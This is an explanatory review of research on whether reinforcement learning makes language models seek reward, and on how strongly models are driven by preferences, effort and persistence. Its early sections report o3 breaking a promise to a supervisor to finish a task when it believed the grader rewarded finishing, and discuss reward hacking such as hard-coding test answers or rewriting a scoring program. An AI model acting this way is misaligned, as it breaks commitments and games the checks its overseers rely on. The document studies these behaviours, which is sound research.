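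Researchers trained a copy of a model on thousands of invented documents about two authorities with opposite preferences. For example, the grader that scores the model's code might reward single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate. The documents covered two authorities because a model that learned only about the grader might follow its preference just to be helpful, assuming that everyone else wanted the same thing.

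In the most striking test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its programming task. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

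In the noisy-choice model, let g be the grader's pull on the AI, d the leadership's pull, and b the AI's leaning without either. The log-odds of breaking the promise are b + g − d in the first column and b − g + d in the second. For the late version, they are 1.90 and −2.31, so g − d, the difference between the two pulls, is about 2.1. For the early version, it is about 0.4.

The test therefore measures only how much more the grader matters to the model than the leadership does. A larger difference could mean that the model cares more about the grader or less about its developers. More consistent choices by the late version can't explain the result alone, because they would multiply both early log-odds by the same positive number. Both were negative and would have stayed negative, but one of the late log-odds is well above zero.

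Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in coding style. On average across 14 tests, the grader gained influence during training compared with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, while the balance among those three changed much less. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b before and after Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained it in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. Swapping the preferences shifted one of the model's coding habits towards the grader's choice by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 afterwards. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

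This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model for which expected reward is an incentive. However, the o3 results come from a single training run, and the method assumes that the documents changed little besides the models' beliefs. The documents also varied which behaviour the grader rewards, but not the size of the reward. Documents in which the grader gives 1 point in some and 10 in others would directly test the effect of reward size.

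### Wanting reward or wanting to solve the task

Turner argued in 2025 that the reward hacking seen by then did not show that models sought reward. The term covers both specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests, and reward optimisation, in which it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, such as by rewriting the scoring program to return the highest possible number. Turner thinks almost all known cases are specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

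He doesn't think written reasoning settles the matter either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

A reader of Turner's essay proposed a middle view, that models like o3 want to "solve the task". On this view, they will invent tricks that training never rewarded, as long as the result fits their idea of a solved task. That idea is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so tampering with the tests can count as solving the task. But such a model would not want a high score that came without a task.

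The two readings predict the same behaviour whenever solving the task is what earns the reward, and differ elsewhere:

| Situation | Model that wants to solve the task | Model that wants reward |
|---|---|---|
| The grader favours a style that doesn't affect whether the code works | Ignores the grader's taste | Adopts the style |
| The grader rewards admitting failure over finishing | Finishes anyway | Admits failure |
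| The model is sure that nobody will score its work | Works as usual | Has no reason to work |
| The model can set its own score without doing the task | Does the task | Sets the score |

The late version of o3 leaned towards reward in the first two situations. It followed the grader's preference about quotation marks, and it usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who favours the other reading could answer that the model takes "the task" to mean whatever the grader will approve. The last two situations would then be needed to tell the two readings apart, but the studies of o3 didn't test them.

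Turner's own standard is close to the last row. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that, across varied tasks, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time by interfering with the reward signal. Following a grader's preferences doesn't meet that standard, but it is enough for expected reward to affect what a model does. That is all that's required for reward size to act as an incentive.

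A model may instead have a strong trained urge without pursuing anything. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes a dispute about this. One side argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus hardly ever acts on information that should change its behaviour if it were trying to satisfy a user, or even to fool a careless judge. The other side cites the experiment with invented documents. Both could be right about different models, or about one model in different settings.

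### A toy model of how reward-seeking emerges

If some training runs produce reward-seekers and others don't, something in the training must make the difference. *Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, offers a simple mathematical model of what that might be. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, then

$$\text{expected reward} = p\,S + (1-p)\,L$$

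S is the average reward of the attempts with such reasoning, and L is the average reward of the other attempts. The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill. It calls L the local skill because the other attempts rely on habits that work in one training environment (a kind of task and its scorer) and may be useless in another.

Three quantities determine the outcome:

- The skill gap, S − L, is how much more the model earns when it reasons about reward.
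- Learnability is how fast training improves each skill, and how fast it changes the habit of reasoning about reward.
- Transfer is how much training in one environment changes the model in others.

In a single environment, plain policy-gradient training changes z, the log-odds of reasoning about reward, at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\,p(1-p)\,(S-L)$$

where α is the learnability of the habit. This is the formula for a policy with two options, except that the options are now two ways of thinking. If p starts very small, the habit grows very slowly. Meanwhile the model practises its local skill on nearly every attempt, which can close the gap before the habit has spread.

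Training in more environments can change this. Suppose α is 1 and, in each environment, the skill gap is 0.5 for 20 units of training before the local skill catches up. Each environment then gives a total push of 10. A model that starts by reasoning about reward once in a thousand attempts needs a total push of about 1,014 to reason about it half the time, so one environment barely changes how often it does. But if the habit transfers fully between environments and local skills don't transfer at all, the pushes add up, and about 101 environments are enough. A model that starts at one attempt in 10,000 needs about 1,002 environments.

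*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in similarity and difficulty. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to become dominant. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise stresses that what a model learns can depend on the strategies it starts with.

Reward size does not affect the result of this calculation. If every reward is ten times as large, the skill gap is worth ten times as much reward, but the local skill also improves ten times as fast, so the gap closes in a tenth of the time. The total push in each environment is still 10, and the model still needs about 101 environments.

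The prediction depends on untested assumptions. Reasoning about reward must help on average, and it must transfer at least as well as local skills do. The essay also assumes that the effects of different environments simply add up, and that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help the model when it reasons about reward. Its author considers the second of these unrealistic. A commenter objects that the essay doesn't account for the extra reasoning required. If thinking about the grader helps only a model that can already do the task, improving the local skill alone might work better.

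The essay proposes testing this on small language models with skill gaps that researchers create on purpose. The o3 results fit the idea that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they come from one run with one mixture of tasks, so they can't show whether diversity was the cause.

### Putting the scoring rules in the prompt

A model normally has to work out from experience what its training rewards. In *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) list the scoring rules in the prompt during training, a method called MeRF. The model therefore gets information about reward as text as well as through changes to its weights.

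Their main task was a set of logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The prompt explained that a correct answer scored 2, a clear but wrong one −1.5 and an unreadable one −2, with 1 more point for the right format and 1 less for the wrong one. These were the real rewards, and the models trained with GRPO. The researchers then tested the models without the rules in the prompt:

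| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 13% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 27% | 72% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 79% | 86% |

On four sets of mathematics problems, the average score on a single attempt rose from 33.4% with ordinary training to 36.8%.

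The details suggest that seeing the rules helped the models explore better, rather than making them try harder for a reward they knew about. Reading the rules didn't help an untrained model. During training, though, models that saw them were more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, which gave GRPO more correct answers to learn from. Models given ordinary training more often learned to earn only easy points, such as those for the right format.

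Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that promised points for wrong answers, while training still rewarded correct ones. Learning was unstable at first, but the model came to give correct answers and eventually outperformed ordinary training. It may have stopped caring about the promised points or stopped believing it would get them, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

The researchers call the scoring rules a "motivation", but they measured accuracy and never let a model trade points for something else. The trained models also did about as well without the rules as with them. This would be expected if the rules had helped them learn a skill, although a model that seeks reward might have assumed that it was being scored anyway.

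The method could separate the effect of reward size on training updates from its effect on a model that reads it. If developers multiplied every score by 100, GRPO's rescaling would keep the updates the same, but the prompt would list 200 points for a correct answer instead of 2. Any difference in how hard the model worked would have to come from reading the larger number. Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

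## Measuring how strongly language models are driven

Several teams have measured what trained language models choose, how hard they work and how soon they give up. Each team measured only one or two of the six things that "strongly motivated" can mean, so two results can both be right even if they seem to conflict. For example, a model might nearly always choose one outcome over another but work no harder for it than for the other.

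### What models choose

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Three of the four sets of outcomes were about saving lives, such as those of 1,000 people from a particular country or 60 giant pandas, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The researchers used each model's choices to give every outcome a score, called its elicited utility. They fitted the scores so that a larger gap between two scores meant the model chose the higher-scoring outcome more often. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

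These choices had no consequences for the models, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model picked one of two questions to answer. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited abstract reflection, a category the researchers had based on what models write when they can write anything. Requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations came out near the bottom. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time, a log-odds of about 3.5.

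In another experiment, models chose between a short version of a job and one twice as long. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Even when the tedious and creative jobs required the same amount of text, models usually chose the short version more often if the work was tedious. They acted as if they were averse to effort, and more so when the work was tedious.

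### Whether more capable models have stronger preferences

Wang and colleagues also measured the strength of each model's preferences by the average distance of its choice probabilities from 50%. A model that chose at random would score 0, and one that chose its favourite 90% of the time in every pair would score 0.4. More capable models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51 for the questions and 0.55 for a set of professional tasks.

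More capable models may score higher without caring more about what they do, because choice probabilities depend on how consistently a model chooses as well as on how strong its preferences are. A more capable model could, for example, choose more consistently because it reads the options more accurately. In the experiment with questions, more capable models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as would be expected if they chose more consistently.

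The results on tedious work are ambiguous in the same way. The gap between tedious and creative jobs grew with capability. Among models that reason before answering, it grew because the more capable ones chose short versions of tedious jobs and long versions of creative jobs more often. Greater consistency would strengthen both tendencies.

### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

If elicited utilities measure how much a model wants an outcome, a model should work harder when a preferred outcome depends on its success. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and named what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it ranked in the top third and once for one it ranked in the bottom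 third.

Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing what the sponsor had offered. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| A plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 1.20 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) against "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 0.46 |
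| A harmful outcome against no sponsor | 40.5% | −0.38 |

The plea clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the preferred outcome did so in none. The uncertainty range around the 51.2% reaches 53.6%, or log-odds of 0.14, about an eighth of the plea's effect. Part of the plea's advantage may come from length, since the plea made failure reports 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to favour longer reports.

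The plea could still improve the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility between the outcomes did not produce more wins, so the problem was not that the gap was too small. The models did no better work when they could save 1,000 people than when the competition had no prize. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that elicited utilities don't identify desires that motivate language models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Their experiment is good evidence against a general link between utility and quality, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. In three of the four sets, even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives, so a model that wanted to help might work equally hard for any of them, just as a doctor with a favourite patient might treat every patient with the same care.

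The quality of the models' work dropped when success would lead to harmful outcomes, so the models took some account of what their success would lead to. The researchers excluded outright refusals, but they chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The drop could therefore come from a desire to prevent the harm, or from a milder form of the trained habit of refusing.

### Retrying a payment that always fails

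*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploratory experiment in which models seemed to try harder for outcomes they liked. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro access to a Bitcoin wallet and asked them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error. The researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up, in 50 runs for each recipient. They also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like a $10 donation to that recipient.

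All three models tended to try more often for recipients they rated highly. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. Squared, these figures mean that liking can account for 38%, 25% and 18% of the variation between recipients. With only about 16 recipients per model, a correlation must be near 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so Claude's is clear, GPT-5.5's is borderline and Gemini's is too low.

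In one version, the models could choose the recipient themselves. Claude and Gemini then tried more often than they did for any recipient the researchers assigned, including recipients the models had chosen. In 68% of these runs, Gemini was still trying after about 149 attempts, when the researchers stopped it to limit costs.

A count like this can make one model seem far more driven than another. Suppose a model decides after each failure whether to try again, and the log-odds of trying again are always z. The average number of attempts is then

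$$1 + e^{z}$$

A model that tries again 80% of the time makes 5 attempts on average, and one that tries again 99% of the time makes 100. That is 20 times as many attempts, but the log-odds of trying again rise only from 1.4 to 4.6. Adding about 0.7 to the log-odds doubles the average number of retries at any starting point. To compare two recipients fairly, researchers should therefore use the ratio of their retry counts rather than the difference.

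A model may also retry a payment for reasons other than wanting it to succeed. Some of the error messages included advice to try again, so a persistent model may just have been following that advice. In one run, Claude tried to pay an animal charity three times, waiting longer each time. It then stopped, told the user that no money had left the wallet, and offered to keep trying. A careful assistant with no interest in the charity could have done the same.

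Caution might explain some of the low counts. All three models refused to pay a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs. Betley and colleagues left refusals out of the count, but a model that is somewhat reluctant to pay a recipient might agree and then give up early, and that reluctance would explain both its low rating and its few attempts.

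### Why liking affected retries but not quality

The two experiments measured different things. Retrying a payment takes one simple decision, while writing a better essay takes many small decisions about words and arguments, which a slight preference for the outcome may not affect. The plea for effort may have worked because it asked directly for better writing.

They also differ in how the outcome was connected to the task. The recipient was part of the task in the payment experiment, while the outcome in the writing experiment depended only indirectly on the task, through winning a competition. A model might not have believed in the sponsor or expected extra effort to change the result. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, where the outcome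 was again part of the task. Those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed other tasks.

Two further experiments could separate these explanations:

| | The outcome is a consequence of success | The outcome is part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality of the work** | The writing competition: no clear effect | Write an appeal for a charity that the model likes or dislikes |
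| **Number of retries** | Retry a payment to a neutral account, which triggers a donation if it succeeds | The Bitcoin payment: more attempts for liked recipients |

If liking increased the number of retries even when the donation was only a consequence, the difference in measurement would be the better explanation. If liking improved the appeals, the better explanation would be the connection to the task. The two teams tested different models, and Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced ones because of their cost, so researchers would have to use the same models throughout.

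### Reported motivation, effort and encouragement

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models generally gave high ratings to programming tasks and low ones to repetitive tasks, such as counting from 1 to 1 billion. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the researchers asked the same question twice.

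The models also tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, even though they gave the ratings and made the choices in separate conversations. When researchers offered a model the same pair of tasks twice and it chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points above the other on average.

The ratings that the models gave in advance were more weakly linked to the quality of their work. A language model graded the finished tasks, and its overall grades had a correlation of 0.33 with those ratings. The correlation with answer length was only 0.18. Ability may explain part of these correlations, since a model that gives counting to a billion a low rating and then fails to do it may simply have predicted its own failure.

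Nahum and colleagues added short statements to the prompts to test whether motivation affects performance. Promising $1,000 for success raised the models' ratings and made the models more likely to choose the task. Saying that effort would make no real difference had the opposite effect. Discouraging statements also reliably reduced effort and performance, but encouraging ones had mixed effects across models. The threat of losing money generally had a larger effect than the promise of gaining it.

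The models could neither receive nor spend the money, so these effects may come from what they have read about people. The researchers asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do some of the same tasks. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about humans and 0.39 with those about AI. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, as people expected of humans but not of AI.

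Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025, using a measure that separates effort from ability. They found that most of the models did not make full use of their skills, although the main tasks involved at most five blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured once and moved on.

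The models may have stopped measuring because they weren't trying hard, or because they were trading accuracy off against another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that stopped for that reason might be driven to measure accurately but also to finish quickly.

Encouragement had a limited effect here too. On one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its skills allowed.

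### Sticking with a goal

Persistence is useful only while the goal is worth pursuing. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models play a fishing game that psychologists had used to study how people stick with goals. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and the player adds one kind to a net. A full net earns a point, but switching to another kind empties the net.

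Suppose the net can hold 33 units and already contains 10 units of crab. If the game keeps offering 2 units of crab or 6 of fish per round, filling the net with crab takes another 12 rounds, while starting over with fish takes 6. The player should switch to fish, even though it means losing the crab.

The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to switch or stay. This indifference point measures how much a player will give up to keep its current goal. It is 0 for a perfect player and higher for one that sticks with its goal too long.

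| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched so rarely that the researchers couldn't calculate its indifference point. It abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. By this measure it was the most persistent player, but it persisted with one kind of seafood and was poor at pursuing its assigned goal, which was to score as many points as possible. It filled fewer nets than people did.

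In each round of the main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues, the player chose a potion to make and then guessed its recipe. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, but GPT-5 got the recipe right in 87% of rounds and Claude in 7%. The two models were therefore equally persistent, but GPT-5 was mostly repeating a success and Claude was mostly repeating a failure.

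One possible reason for sticking with a bad choice is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for this effect by describing projects with poor prospects, with and without a sentence about past investment. Adding such a sentence raises the share of people who choose to continue by about 35 percentage points. The effect on the model was at most 2 points in all 12 versions of the test. But answering a question about a failing project is different from playing 300 rounds of a game, and Claude may have had another reason to stay.

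### Whether the measures agree

If a model had a single level of drive, its preferences in one situation should predict what it does in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using three games in which a player's own interests can conflict with those of the group or the environment. They also gave the models 15 standard tests that economists use to measure such preferences. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences the researchers inferred from one game did help to predict behaviour in the others.

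To infer these preferences, Abels and colleagues accounted for other influences on each move, such as tendencies to ignore later rounds, choose inconsistently or repeat the previous action. Leaving these out can make a preference seem stronger than it is. For example, a model that tends to repeat its last action will seem to strongly prefer whatever it happened to choose first.

Across all these studies, agreement depends heavily on how similar the two measures are:

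| Measures | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A model's choices and its other choices between the same kinds of outcome | 94.4% predicted correctly |
| Reported motivation and choice of task | Consistently chosen tasks rated 12 points higher |
| Liking for a recipient and payment attempts | Correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Reported motivation before a task and graded performance | Correlation of 0.33 |
| Standard preference tests and behaviour in games | Inconsistent |
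| Elicited utility and quality of writing | None detected |

The main evidence for a more general level of drive comes from Everitt and colleagues, who ranked models by how fully the models used their abilities. The ranking was roughly the same across four tasks. Except among the Gemini models, it also mostly matched how willing the models were to rebuild a fallen tower. However, every task involved stacking or measuring blocks, so the results may only reflect how each model approaches block puzzles.

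Some preferences are also easy to override. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 still favored the activities it liked, with a correlation of about 0.8 between how much it liked an activity and how often it chose it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation was 0.68. When the models had a tool that flipped a coin, they let the coin decide, and both correlations fell to about zero. Without the tool, the models may also have been choosing what they thought the friends would enjoy, since their ratings of that correlated with their choices almost as strongly.

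Betley and colleagues found another bias that was harder to remove. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

These tests measure resistance to instructions and tools, but leave two other ways a motivation can be strong largely unmeasured. None of the teams measured how much further training it would take to remove a preference, or disabled part of a network to see how much that part influenced the model's behaviour.

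### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the model preferences they found do not favor the tasks on which developers train models most. If frequent or large rewards made models want a task more, one might expect them to prefer those tasks. The models avoided tedious work, even though developers often reward models for doing it. Many of the models had also had intensive training in programming, but they preferred abstract reflection to solving technical problems. Nothing obvious in training explains why they disliked tasks from the property business.

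Other results do fit the training. The models preferred questions that gave them more opportunity to be helpful and avoided those that risked causing harm, as developers intend. They also ranked professional and technical work above other occupations. Wang and colleagues could not compare the finished models with versions from before this training, so they couldn't tell which preferences the training had created, strengthened or left unchanged. A model may also have learned some of its dislikes from text, in which people often complain about tedious work.

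These results also don't test the effect of reward size, because the researchers didn't know what rewards the models had received. None of the studies described here trained copies of a model with rewards of different sizes and then compared the copies' preferences, persistence or resistance to further training.

A direct test could use two kinds of task, such as repairing code and translating. Researchers would train one copy of a model with a reward of 1 for success at either task, another with 10 for either, and a third with 10 for repairs and 1 for translations. They would then let the copies choose between the tasks, count how often they retried impossible tasks, and measure how much training it took to reverse each preference. They would have to repeat this with several random seeds, because some maze agents developed different preferences when only the seed differed.

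GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, so all three copies should turn out alike, apart from chance. Without that rescaling, and with the Adam optimiser, the copies that received equal rewards for both tasks should be similar, but the third copy's updates would come mainly from repairs, so it should learn those faster than translation. Only tests after training could show whether it also preferred repairs or kept trying longer when a repair failed.
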